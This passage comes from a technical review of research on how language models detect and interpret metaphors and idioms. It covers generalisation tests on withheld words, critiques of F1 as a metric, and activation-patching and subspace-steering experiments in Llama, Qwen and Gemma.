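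A "word" here is a particular form, so "bashed" counts as new even if "bash" was in the training data. BERT's F1 on new forms was 63.8 when the training data included another inflection of the word, 54.9 when it included only a derived relative (such as "warmth" for "warm"), and 47.4 when it included neither. Synonyms also seemed to help, as F1 was 58.4 for new forms with a synonym in the training data and 44.2 for the rest. Neidlein and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors can generalise, for instance from "attacked my argument" to "bashed my argument".

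The synonym result is weaker than it looks, partly because F1 tends to be lower when metaphors are rarer. About 24% of the new forms with a familiar synonym were metaphorical, compared with 8% of the others. From the published accuracies, we estimate that BERT found about 59% of the metaphors among forms with a familiar synonym and wrongly marked 14% of the literal words as metaphorical. Among the other forms, it found about 43% of the metaphors and wrongly marked 4% of the literal words. BERT therefore labelled a larger share of the first group metaphorical, both rightly and wrongly, and it is unclear whether it was any better at distinguishing metaphorical from literal use.

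### Novel metaphors or rare words?

BERT also missed a larger share of the metaphors that crowdworkers had scored as novel. It found just under 60% of the 828 with a novelty score above 0.2, and over 70% of the 2,876 with a lower score. Among words that were not in the training data, the share it found also fell, from 66% for the most conventional metaphors to 38% for the most novel. Neidlein and colleagues conclude that much of the detectors' success comes from recognising established senses of particular words.

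These novelty scores partly measure how rare a word is. Sorting words by their frequency in the VUA data doesn't fully control for this, because common words appeared far more often in BERT's pretraining data. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) warns of a similar problem in studies that relate the scores to the probability a language model assigns to a word. When Reimann and Scheffler defined novelty by whether a dictionary lists the meaning, detectors found a larger share of the novel metaphors than they did under the crowdworkers' scores.

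A test on rare phrases gives a similar result. Uduehi and Bunescu (2024), in *An Expectation-Realization Model for Metaphor Detection*, picked out 237 clear metaphors from LCC that returned fewer than 25 results in a Google search. MelBERT detected 94.5% of them, compared with 83.8% of clear LCC metaphors in general. The words in these rare phrases may well have been familiar from training. A familiar word in an odd combination seems fairly easy to detect, as SPV would predict, and unfamiliar words seem to cause more of the trouble.

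### Thirty common verbs

Kurtyigit and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify a verb from its contextual embedding alone, and withheld common verbs from the fine-tuning data. Because these verbs appear often in RoBERTa's pretraining data, the model had been trained on the words but not on their labels.

The researchers chose 30 verbs from the VUA Verbs training data: ten used mostly metaphorically, such as "break" (92% metaphorical), ten used mostly literally, such as "expect" (8%), and ten in between, such as "find". They removed all 2,358 training examples that had one of these verbs as the target and fine-tuned the detector on the remaining 14,882. They then tested it on 20 of the removed examples for each verb, 600 in total, exactly half of them metaphorical. For comparison, they also tested it on ten new uses of each of 30 verbs that stayed in the training data, such as "take" and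 "write". Of these 300 uses, 49% are metaphorical.

They then tested three kinds of input:

- **The full sentence.** The detector works as usual.
- **The sentence with the verb masked.** The same detector reads the sentence with RoBERTa's mask symbol in place of the verb.
- **The verb's static vector.** A separate logistic regression receives only the verb's entry in the fine-tuned model's input table, before any layer has processed it.

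| Input | Seen verbs: F1 | Seen verbs: accuracy | Withheld verbs: F1 | Withheld verbs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 81.7 | 83% | 67.2 | 72% |
| Verb masked | 74.6 | 75% | 68.1 | 70% |
| Static vector only | 68.9 | 63% | 55.1 | 54% |
| Everything labelled metaphorical | 65.8 | 49% | 66.7 | 50% |

The accuracies and the last row are approximate values calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures and the number of metaphors; the paper does not report them. For withheld verbs in full sentences, for example, a recall of 57.3% means the detector found 172 of the 300 metaphors. With a precision of 81.1%, it must have labelled about 212 uses metaphorical, 40 of them wrongly. It therefore got 260 of the 300 literal uses right, and 432 of all 600 uses, or 72%.

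Kurtyigit and colleagues conclude that the detector handles new verbs mainly by "learning the cue", that is, learning patterns in the context that carry over from one verb to another. "Learning the word", or learning from the labels about a particular verb, further improves its performance on verbs seen in training.

### Why F1 is misleading here

The paper compares its F1 scores with a baseline of 50, the score expected from random guessing. But always answering "metaphor" gives 66.7 on the withheld verbs, and the detector's 67.2 is barely higher. Its accuracy of 72%, however, shows that it does much better than guessing.

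F1 also makes masking look slightly helpful for withheld verbs, although accuracy falls from 72% to 70%. The detector labelled 212 uses metaphorical with the verb visible and about 273 with it masked. It found more metaphors with the verb masked, but made nearly twice as many false alarms. The fall in accuracy is 15 uses out of 600, which could easily be noise.

A tougher comparison is a program that always gives each verb its more common label. It would be right about 71% of the time on the withheld verbs and 69% on the seen ones. The detector does as well as this on the withheld verbs, even though it had no labels for them, which is good evidence that it learned something more general than a list of verbs. On seen verbs it beats the program by 14 points, so it must be using the sentence there too. The static vector's 63% on seen verbs is also better than it looks, because anything that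 gives all uses of a verb the same label can't do much better than 69%.

Kurtyigit and colleagues also checked whether the detector does better on withheld verbs that are more common in English, since that might mean it relies on knowledge of those verbs from pretraining. They found no significant correlation between a verb's frequency and its F1 (−0.13, compared with 0.42 for seen verbs). This is weak evidence, because a verb's F1 depends heavily on how often the verb is metaphorical, which could hide a real effect of frequency. Always answering "metaphor" gives an F1 of 95 on a verb with 90% metaphorical uses and 18 on a verb with 10%.

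### What remains when the verb is masked

Masking the verb cuts the performance gap between seen and withheld verbs by about half, from 14.5 points to 6.5 in F1 and from about 11 to between 5 and 6 in accuracy. Kurtyigit and colleagues nonetheless describe performance on seen verbs as falling to the level of withheld ones, and conclude that the two groups must share the same contextual cues. The remaining gap is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. The two sets also contain different verbs and come from different texts, so one may be easier.

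Another possibility is that masking doesn't fully remove the verb. RoBERTa was pretrained to predict masked words, so the vector at the masked position probably still reflects which verbs would fit there. Uduehi and Bunescu rely on this in their own detector, which compares that vector, as a representation of the expected word, with the vector of the actual word. If the missing verb can be predicted to be "take", the training labels for "take" may still help the detector. A withheld verb has no training labels, although a synonym may have some.

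We could test this by sorting the masked sentences by the probability the original RoBERTa gives the missing verb. If guessing explains the remaining gap, the gap should be largest where the verb is easy to guess and mostly disappear where the verb is hard to guess.

Even a detector that made perfect use of the context would make mistakes without the verb. "Don't twist my words" and "Don't repeat my words" are identical once the verb is masked, but only "twist" is metaphorical. The detector can learn how often the verb in a given position is metaphorical. After "inflation has", for example, many of the likely verbs are metaphors, such as "risen" and "fallen". This helps with detection, but it does not involve comparing a word's meaning in context with its basic meaning. Kurtyigit and colleagues did not test which features of the context the detector relies on.

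For each test use, they also found the ten training examples whose contextual embeddings in the fine-tuned model had the highest cosine similarity to its own, and counted how many had the same label. The share was 78.9% for seen verbs and 69.0% for withheld ones. With the verb masked, the shares were 63.8% and 62.4%. Randomly chosen neighbours would match about 50% of the time.

This supports shared cues better than the classification scores do, because the gap between seen and withheld verbs nearly vanishes. However, the masked vectors separate metaphorical from literal uses only weakly. When the ten neighbours voted on the label, F1 was 78.8 for seen verbs and 63.7 for withheld ones, but only 50.5 and 54.4 with the verb masked. Kurtyigit and colleagues take this to mean that the verb is needed to separate the labels sharply. The low scores may also be partly due to the training data, since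 only 26% of the examples are metaphorical. Where the two kinds of use are mixed together, the vote will tend to favour the literal label and miss metaphors.

These results come from one fine-tuning run of one encoder on English verbs. They could also slightly overstate the detector's performance. The withheld uses come from the training texts, and Kurtyigit and colleagues removed only the examples whose target was a withheld verb. A test sentence may therefore have appeared in the training data with a different verb marked and labeled.

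### The verb alone, through all the layers

The static vector in this experiment isn't an isolated embedding, so we can't use its near-chance accuracy on withheld verbs to judge how much MelBERT could get from a word alone. Boisson and colleagues ran a closer test on the same VUA Verbs data. They fine-tuned BERT on full sentences, on sentences with the target masked, and on the target alone, which BERT processed through all its layers. They tested each version on a random split of the data, where most test verbs also occur in training, and on a split where none do.

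| Input | Random split: F1 | Random split: accuracy | Withheld verbs: F1 | Withheld verbs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 75.1 | 86.2% | 64.7 | 77.0% |
| Verb masked | 57.4 | 77.2% | 54.8 | 73.2% |
| Verb alone | 57.2 | 75.8% | 48.8 | 67.0% |
| Same label for every verb | 44.2 | 71.6% | 47.9 | 68.5% |

The last row gives the F1 from labelling every verb metaphorical and the accuracy from labelling every verb literal.

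For withheld verbs, the context alone does clearly worse than the full sentence here, raising accuracy over labelling everything literal by 4.7 points rather than 8.5. This is despite the masked version having been trained on masked sentences, which should give it an advantage over the masked test in Kurtyigit and colleagues' study. So the verb itself seems to help even when the detector has no labels for it. A plausible reason is that BERT learned the verb's usual meaning in pretraining and can detect whether that meaning fits the sentence. The size of this benefit is uncertain because the two studies used different encoders and withheld different verbs, and the figures for the VUA data come from a single split.

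Given only a withheld verb, without its sentence, BERT was slightly less accurate than labelling everything literal, and its F1 was less than a point above the floor. The embedding of a withheld verb therefore doesn't show whether that verb tends to be metaphorical, at least not in a way that BERT could learn from the other verbs' labels.

MelBERT might still use the isolated vector as a reference point for the word's meaning in context. In that case, the vector should help with withheld words too, whereas a vector that only identifies the word should not. Uduehi and Bunescu provide a comparison that bears on this, although they ran it for a different purpose. They tested MelBERT against a network with only its SPV part, which never receives the word alone:

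| Test | F1, MelBERT | F1, SPV part only |
|---|---|---|
| LCC, random split | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| LCC, target words withheld | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| TroFi, random split | 71.3 | 71.0 |
| TroFi, target words withheld | 62.7 | 62.8 |

The isolated vector gave no advantage on withheld words, which counts against the reference-point explanation. But it gave almost none on the random splits either, so it doesn't seem to have helped much as a label for the word on these datasets. MelBERT's original ablation on the VUA data showed a larger benefit, though part of that may have arisen because the reduced network used for comparison was weak.

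Withholding words from training lowered both networks' scores by over 8 points on TroFi and over 3 on LCC. The larger drop on TroFi, like the poor transfer of probes trained on it, suggests that classifiers learn its labels largely verb by verb.

Masked tests can also mislead, because the way people built a dataset can give away the answer. One set of sentences that Boisson and colleagues used was written for psychology experiments, with one literal and one metaphorical sentence for each noun. When they withheld the test nouns from training, BERT reached 89.7% accuracy with the full sentence, 86.7% with the noun masked and 50% with the noun alone. The rest of the sentence was usually enough to show whether the noun was literal or metaphorical. This is less of a problem in the VUA data, because annotators labelled whole texts instead of writing or choosing sentences to illustrate metaphor.

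### Do large models rely on words or on sentences?

Researchers can't easily withhold a verb from a large generative model, because it learns about metaphor from ordinary text rather than a labelled dataset. They can instead compare its answers about a word with and without the surrounding sentence. In *Unveiling LLMs' Metaphorical Understanding*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 8B, for 20 literal substitutes for a metaphorical word, once with its sentence and once without. They also asked for metaphorical substitutes for literal words.

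The two lists overlapped a good deal. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average scores ranged from 73 to 82 for literal substitutes and from 65 to 79 for metaphorical ones. Ye and colleagues first concluded that the models depend on associations from their training data and not on cues from the context. A revised version, *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (2026), concludes more narrowly that associations with a word can remain stable across contexts, but that this does not prove the models ignore the context.

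The narrower conclusion is more reasonable, but even it rests on a lenient measure. Two lists of 20 words got the full score if they shared even one word. Otherwise, the score was the highest GloVe cosine similarity between a word in one list and a word in the other. Most of the metaphors were also conventional, so a model could give the figurative sense without the sentence. It might suggest "petitioned" for "appealed" with or without the sentence because the word is right either way. Novel metaphors are a better test. Scores were lower for them, although more than half of DeepSeek-R1's pairs of lists still shared a word. It would be more informative to count how many of the 20 words change and check whether the new ones fit the sentence better.

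Ye and colleagues also asked the models to detect metaphors in altered sentences. Shuffling the words reduced the share of metaphors found by GPT-4 from 35% to 13%, by DeepSeek-R1 from 29% to 12%, and by Qwen-Turbo from 30% to 1%. These models were clearly not responding to particular words alone, since shuffling left the words themselves unchanged. DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better on the shuffled sentences than on the intact ones, and Llama stayed near 50% however the sentences were altered.

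Another kind of damage made the models report more metaphors. When Ye and colleagues replaced the metaphorical word with a related word from another part of speech, as in "The council complainant by case stated", GPT-4's share rose to 44% and DeepSeek-R1's to 46%. They suggest that the models treat irregular syntax as a sign of metaphor, much as SPV treats an unusual combination of words. But the test apparently contained no literal sentences, so we can't tell whether the models detected metaphors better or just answered "metaphor" more often. Making the same replacements in literal sentences would be a useful control. Only about 1,300 of the 2,900 sentences had a suitable replacement, so these shares also come from a different set of sentences from the earlier ones.

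Detection may also be a poor guide to whether a model understands a metaphor. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) tested interpretation by asking seven models whether one sentence follows from another when the answer depends on a metaphor. For example, "She remembers everything, no matter how insignificant" is supposed to follow from "Her mind is a steel trap". They then had another language model rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally and asked the same questions again.

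The literal versions were usually harder than the metaphorical ones, which suggests that metaphor was not the main difficulty. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the models, when instructed to reason step by step. The edit distance is the average number of character changes needed to turn one sentence of a pair into the other.

| Dataset | Accuracy, metaphorical | Accuracy, literal | Edit distance, metaphorical | Edit distance, literal |
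|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6 | 24 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12 | 35 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101 | 108 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 86.7% | 24 | 37 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27 | 36 |

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri argue that the models depend more on shared wording and sentence length than on whether a sentence contains a metaphor. In most of these datasets, people or models created the pairs by replacing a few words, so the original sentences overlap heavily. The literal versions are longer and overlap less. In Meta4XNLI, which consists of naturally written text, overlap and accuracy both change little.

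The evidence for shared wording is suggestive but not conclusive. Meta4XNLI has by far the longest sentences and the least overlap, yet the model does better on it than on FLUTE or Fig-QA. The literal versions also contain errors, since some still include metaphors and others change the meaning so that the original answer is no longer right. One rewrite turned a designer's "muse" into someone who "worked as a model". Qwen correctly answered that being a muse doesn't follow from this, but the test counted the answer as a mistake. The rewrite of the "steel trap" sentence said that the woman had "an excellent memory", which doesn't imply that she remembers everything. Literal versions written by people, with the same amount of overlap as the originals, would show whether metaphor itself makes any difference.

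## Interventions on idioms and metaphors in generative models

A probe can detect information that a model doesn't use, so researchers also change vectors while the model is running and check whether its output changes. The main experiments on idioms and metaphors use decoders. These models predict text, so a change in how they interpret a phrase can change the next word.

### Activation patching

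The usual method is activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its vectors.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but replace one vector, at a chosen position and layer, with the saved one.
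3. Let the later layers continue from the replaced vector, and see how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat with other positions and layers.

If a patch changes "Rome" to "Paris", the copied vector carries information about the landmark and later layers use it. Getting a new behaviour by copying in a vector shows that the vector is sufficient for that behaviour, while losing a behaviour by removing a vector shows that the vector is necessary for it. A vector can be sufficient without being necessary if another part of the network holds the same information.

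Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a successful patch only locates vectors related to the difference between the two prompts. This is a serious limitation for work on metaphor because two sentences that differ in whether a word is metaphorical nearly always differ in other ways too, such as in their topic or in how abstract one of the words is. The copied vector can carry all of these differences.

### Why the evidence may come after the verb

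The choice of position matters more in a decoder than in an encoder. A decoder sets the attention weight αᵢⱼ to 0 whenever *j* is greater than *i*, so in the first layer the vector at position *i* can depend only on the tokens up to *i*. The same is true in every later layer, because each one combines only vectors from positions up to *i* in the layer below.

Patching the vector for "twist" from "Don't twist my words" into "Don't twist my arm" would therefore replace one vector with an identical one and change nothing. The model has to store anything it computes about this use of "twist" at "words" or "arm", or at a later token.

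The same problem arises with nouns that come before the words showing they are figurative. In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) give the example of "chain" in "The chain of events led to his downfall". After the sentence, they add a question about the word and take the vector at the end of the question. Patching experiments can instead try every position, or use sentences in which the informative words come before the noun.

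### Retrieving an idiom's meaning

Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, chose 245 English idioms that also have a plausible literal meaning. They put each one into a sentence that breaks off before giving a reason, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". If the model processes the idiom figuratively, it should continue with a word like "sick", and if literally, with a word like "angry".

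To produce lists of such words, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote a figurative paraphrase ("He would die because he was so") and a literal one ("He would kick the container because he was so"). The figurative list contains the 20 next words that were most likely after the first paraphrase relative to the second, and the literal list contains the 20 at the other extreme. The main experiments measured the total probability that Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer decoder, gives to each list. The lists are noisy. For "They were up the creek", the literal list sensibly includes "fishing" and "river", but the figurative list includes "new", "long" and "day".

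Oh and colleagues first knocked out one component at a time at the idiom's tokens, replacing its output with the average over all the idiom sentences. This removes whatever the component adds for that particular idiom. Knocking out attention in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) lowered the figurative probability by 0.30 and raised the literal probability by 0.16. Knocking out attention or the MLP, the small network that transforms each vector separately, elsewhere in layers 0 to 3 had broadly similar effects. From layer 4 on, knockouts changed almost nothing.

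Knocking out the same components in layer 1 did less damage to the two paraphrases than to the idioms, so these components seem to matter more for idioms than for sentences in general. Oh and colleagues conclude that the early layers retrieve the figurative meaning and suppress the literal one. They found the same effect in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5.

The evidence is better for retrieval than for suppression. The probabilities of all possible next words sum to 1, so when the figurative words lose probability, other words must gain it. Some of that gain would go to the literal words even if the early layers did nothing to suppress them. A useful test would be whether the literal words gained more than unrelated words that were equally likely to begin with.

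The weak effect of later knockouts does not establish Oh and colleagues' conclusion that later tokens no longer use the idiom's vectors. Knocking out a component removes only what that component would have added. The vectors still hold everything that earlier layers put there, and later tokens can still read it.

To test whether the early components are sufficient for the figurative reading, they next copied the output of the early MLPs and 20 selected attention heads (the separate attention operations within a layer) from the idiom sentence into the literal paraphrase. The figurative probability rose by 0.17 on average and the literal probability fell by 0.29, while copying random components changed both by less than 0.01. The standard deviations, 0.49 and 0.58, were much larger than the averages, so some idioms may have moved the wrong way.

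Of the 20 selected heads, 18 are in layers 0 to 3, but only 4 of the 20 random heads listed as a control are. Late components had little effect on anything in the knockout tests, so random heads from the same early layers would make a fairer control. Copying early outputs from "kick the bucket" into "kick the container" may also come close to giving the model the word "bucket". The figurative reading would then return because the model had detected the idiom again, which wouldn't show which component stores its meaning.

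### Two routes to the next word

In the idiom sentence, "because" is the first token after the idiom, so its vector can draw on the whole phrase. Oh and colleagues compared the model's vectors at "because" with a separate model's embeddings of the literal and figurative paraphrases. They measured whether the same idioms are neighbours in both sets of vectors. After layer 4, the vectors at "because" matched the figurative paraphrases better than the literal ones.

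They then patched vectors to see how each meaning reaches the final prediction. In one test, they replaced the vector at "because" with the one from a paraphrase. In the other, they replaced the vectors at the idiom's tokens but restored the original vector at "because", so that any change had to take another route. The table gives the largest changes at any layer:

| Vectors replaced | Source | Change in figurative probability | Change in literal probability |
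|---|---|---|---|
| "because" | Figurative paraphrase | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| "because" | Literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Idiom, with "because" restored | Figurative paraphrase | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Idiom, with "because" restored | Literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that the figurative meaning passes mainly through "because", while the literal meaning goes more directly from the idiom to the prediction. The claim about the literal meaning is well supported. Removing the literal meaning from the direct route lowered the score for the literal words by 0.25, compared with 0.09 when the patch was at "because".

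The first half is less clear. Removing the figurative meaning lowered the figurative words' scores by 0.10 on either route, so the figurative meaning may pass through both about equally. The "direct" route is also not entirely direct, since only "because" gets its original vector back and "he was" can still pass information on. Even so, the results make it unlikely that the model discards the literal reading once it has recognised an idiom.

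### Idioms with a disambiguating context

Both readings also persist when an earlier sentence makes clear which one is right. Oh and colleagues added contexts such as "His breath rattled after every step" for the figurative reading and "The vending machine ate his coins" for the literal one. They kept only cases where the context moved the model's predictions in the right direction.

After a figurative context, knocking out early MLPs lowered the figurative probability by up to 0.62. After a literal context, knocking out the MLP in layer 1 still lowered it by 0.33. The model therefore seems to retrieve the figurative meaning to some extent even when the context is literal.

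Attention in layers 3 to 7 then partly corrects the interpretation. After a literal context, knocking out this attention raised the probability of the figurative meaning and lowered that of the literal one, the reverse of the effect in the earliest layers. Context can have this effect at the idiom only because it precedes the idiom. If the vending machine appeared in the next sentence, the decoder would have to correct the interpretation at a later token.

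### The same question in Gemma

*Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) studied 8 idioms in Gemma 2 2B and also found that the figurative meaning forms early. Gomes compared the vectors at the ends of "That was a piece of cake" and "That was easy". Their cosine was about 0.6 by layer 4, while the cosine for altered versions such as "That was a slice of cake" stayed below about 0.45.

The altered versions share nearly all their words with the idiom, so this comparison controls for word overlap better than the earlier one between idioms and their paraphrases in BERT. It provides some evidence that the vector at the end of an idiom represents the idiom's meaning. However, the sample is tiny, and Gomes's method required idioms that showed this pattern.

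To find the responsible components, Gomes replaced connections between the idiom's tokens with those from the altered sentences, and kept the ones whose replacement noticeably changed the cosine. For "a piece of cake", the tokens exchanged information in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 and 4. Almost all of this happened at the idiom's last token, as we would expect in a decoder, where the representation of "piece" can't use information from "cake" because "cake" comes later.

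One attention head in layer 2 mattered for six of the eight idioms. Gomes tested whether it responds to idioms in general by measuring how strongly the last word of one idiom matches the first word of another. "Bucket" scored 72 with "kicked", 50 with "hit", 10 with "missed" and 22 with "faced". The other three idioms in the test also matched their own verbs best, so the head seems to recognise particular word combinations rather than idioms in general. The head isn't very exact, since words such as "pail" still averaged 66 with "kicked" when they replaced "bucket".

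These interventions measure the effect on a vector in layer 4 or 5, not on the text that Gemma produces. They therefore show how the model builds the figurative meaning, but not whether it later uses that meaning. Oh and colleagues' tests on the next word are better evidence of use.

### Patching a metaphor at the full stop

A model can learn "kick the bucket" as a unit, but it can't learn every metaphor this way. A general marker for metaphorical use would be more efficient. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li and colleagues (a different team from BasicBERT's) looked for such a marker in seven instruction-tuned models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

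Their identification prompt contains four sentences labelled "metaphoric" or "literal", then a new sentence and the words "This sentence is:". One pair of new sentences is "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry". They copied the vector at each position and layer from one run into the other and measured the change in the log probabilities of the two labels.

Patching had strong effects at three groups of positions. Patching "skin" or "wit" changed the answer because the prompts differ there. Patching the final colon, from which the model predicts the label, also changed it. The third group was the full stop after the sentence and the word just before it. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the full stop had its strongest effect at layer 11 of 32, a similar relative depth to the layers where probes of encoders detect metaphor best. Li and colleagues suggest that the vectors there encode whether the sentence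 is metaphorical.

A strong effect at the full stop is not specific to metaphor. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that models also gather information about sentiment at commas and full stops, and that these tokens are sometimes as important as the phrases before them. In Li and colleagues' interpretation task, the model reads "The puzzle is rocket science" and decides whether "The puzzle is difficult" or "The puzzle is easy" is an apt paraphrase. The full stop after the paraphrase again had a strong effect, although both prompts contained the same metaphor. The full stop is a convenient place for a model to store any kind of conclusion about a finished sentence.

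Li and colleagues dropped a dataset of metaphorical verbs because the models did too poorly on it. Those verbs are the case where interpretation depends most on a later token. In "The wit is dry", the noun comes before the adjective, so even a decoder can interpret "dry" as it reads the word. Their results don't show whether a model handles "Don't twist my words", where the noun comes after the verb, in the same way.

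### Swapping a learned subspace

Patching the whole vector at the full stop transfers all its information about the sentence. To isolate the part that matters for metaphor, Li and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023). DAS searches for a small set of directions to swap between runs, because a single number in a vector often mixes several kinds of information.

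Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that should output "true" only if both its inputs are 1. It rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees to get two internal numbers, and outputs "true" if these add up to more than 1.8. The internal numbers are −0.34 and 0.94 for the inputs (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1).

Suppose we want to change only the first input from 0 to 1 by swapping internal numbers. Copying the first internal number gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". If we undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate again, we get 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the output becomes "true". The information about the first input was spread across both internal numbers.

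DAS learns which directions to use by gradient descent. If *R* is a matrix whose columns are *k* directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, the patched vector is

*h*′ = *h* − *RR*ᵀ*h* + *RR*ᵀ*h*ₛ

where *h* is the vector in the current run and *h*ₛ is the one from the other run. The second term removes the part of *h* that lies along the chosen directions, and the third puts in the corresponding part of *h*ₛ. The rest of *h* stays the same. Li and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and trained *R* for 1,000 steps to make the answer switch between "literal" and "metaphoric". The best subspaces had 16 or 32 directions, compared with 4,096 numbers in a full Llama 3.1 8B vector.

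On held-out adjective sentences, the swap changed the answer as intended in 64% of cases for Llama 3.1 70B, 84% for Qwen 2.5 72B, and 69% to 83% for the other five models. A small part of the vector can therefore control most of the answers, though a sizeable minority must depend on something outside it.

### Do different metaphors share a direction?

The sentences came from eight domains of adjective meaning, such as temperature ("warm") and texture ("smooth"). Li and colleagues trained one subspace on all eight together and a separate one for each domain. The table gives the share of held-out cases in which swapping each kind of subspace changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer:

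| Domain | Subspace trained on this domain | Subspace trained on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 32% | 50% |
| Depth | 34% | 91% |
| Light | 32% | 73% |
| Strength | 61% | 97% |
| Substance | 31% | 81% |
| Taste | 65% | 84% |
| Temperature | 47% | 57% |
| Texture | 34% | 71% |

The shared subspace did better in every domain, and Li and colleagues conclude that it captures a general concept of metaphor. They call this transfer, but the shared subspace had training examples from all eight domains, so only the test sentences were new. Training on seven domains and testing on the eighth would be a much better test of generality.

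The shared subspace also had more training data. Li and colleagues tried to control for this in Gemma 2 9B by matching the number of examples per domain to the smallest domain, which had 255. The shared subspace still did better or about as well in six of the eight domains. But if they took 255 examples from each domain, the shared subspace still had about 2,040 in total, eight times as many as the smallest domain's own subspace.

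The low scores of the separate subspaces are also suspicious. In Qwen 2.5 72B, the subspace trained on depth adjectives worked in only 8% of held-out depth cases, while the shared subspace worked in 72%. Training on single domains probably failed in some cases, so the shared subspace's higher scores are weak evidence that the domains share a mechanism.

Li and colleagues got better evidence of generality by testing transfer between adjective and noun sentences. They used a simpler direction, the average vector of metaphorical sentences minus the average vector of literal ones. The noun sentences, such as "The breeze is ice" and "The breeze is cold", have a different structure from the adjective sentences. In the table, 0 means that adding or subtracting the direction did not change Llama 3.1 8B's average answer, and 1 means that it moved the average all the way to the other class's average.

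| Direction from | Tested on | Metaphorical to literal | Literal to metaphorical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Adjectives | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Nouns | Nouns | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Adjectives | Nouns | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Nouns | Adjectives | 0.23 | 0.67 |

(The paper's appendix gives 0.36 instead of 0.45 for nouns tested on nouns.) The direction from nouns worked at least as well on adjectives as the adjectives' own direction did, while transfer from adjectives to nouns was weaker. Results in other models varied widely. Transfer from adjectives to nouns gave 0.02 and 0.15 in Mistral 7B, but 0.40 and 0.56 in Qwen 2.5 7B. At least some models seem to handle the two kinds of sentence partly in the same way when prompted for a label.

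### Steering generated explanations

Li and colleagues next tested whether the subspace they had trained on labels also affects free text. The prompt gives five example sentences, each with the meaning of its adjective. For example, "warm" in "The welcome was warm" means affectionate, and "smooth" in "The stone was smooth" means having an even surface. The model then explains a new adjective while the intervention changes the model's vectors at every generated token.

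Another model, Qwen 2.5 72B, judged whether each explanation described a literal or a metaphorical meaning. When one of the researchers labelled 100 explanations by hand, the two agreed on 79. The table gives the range across the seven models for the share of explanations that changed category:

| Intended change | Average difference | Learned subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Literal to metaphorical | 26–52% | 12–47% |
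| Metaphorical to literal | 3–28% | 9–19% |

Llama 3.1 8B explained "icy" in a sentence about pavement as "extremely cold and slippery" before steering and as "extremely cold and unfriendly" after it. It explained a "clear" broth as "transparent and easy to understand". Li and colleagues also show failures. For example, the explanation of a rough landscape stayed literal under both methods.

These results required a strength setting, α, of 5. At α = 1, the interventions changed few explanations. In Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, they made at most 8% of the literal explanations metaphorical and none of the metaphorical ones literal. The formula for the learned subspace shows how large a push α = 5 is. If *c* is the part of the current vector in the subspace and *μ* is the average for the target class, the new part is

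*c* + α(*μ* − *c*)

At α = 1 this equals *μ*, a typical value for the target class. At α = 5 it is *μ* + 4(*μ* − *c*), which overshoots *μ* by four times the distance between *c* and *μ*. The model rarely if ever produces such vectors when processing ordinary sentences. The experiment therefore shows that a large intervention in the subspace can change the model's explanations, but not that the model normally relies on the subspace to explain a metaphor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the subspace may be specific to the labelling task, and that the model may use a different one to generate text.

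### Analysis: metaphor, abstractness or the requested answer?

At least two other explanations could account for much of the evidence for a general metaphor direction. The subspace might track how abstract the noun is, or it might encode the requested answer. Li and colleagues tested neither explanation directly, so the points for and against them here are inferences from the published results.

Many pairs in the adjective data contrast a concrete noun with an abstract one, such as skin and wit, or warm coffee and a warm welcome. A subspace that encoded only whether the noun was abstract could therefore change many of the answers. The generation test doesn't rule this out, because the judge's instructions define a literal meaning as physical, concrete or sensory, and a metaphorical one as abstract, figurative or emotional. Steering the model towards abstract or emotional language would count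 as success even if it had nothing to do with metaphor. One explanation steered towards the literal meaning describes a "smooth" player as having a flat surface and being "not necessarily emotionally complex", which looks like the same effect in the opposite direction.

Ghosh and Jiang used concreteness alone to separate figurative nouns from literal ones. They subtracted the average vector for abstract nouns from the average for concrete nouns in Wikipedia sentences, using human concreteness ratings and no labels for figurative language, and combined these differences across layers into one direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, a random figurative noun from the VU Amsterdam data scored as more abstract on this direction than a random literal noun 95.7% of the time. A classifier trained on the full vectors and on labels from the same data reached 97.6%. Even when both sentences used the same noun,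 the direction separated the figurative use from the literal one about 90% of the time from the middle layers on.

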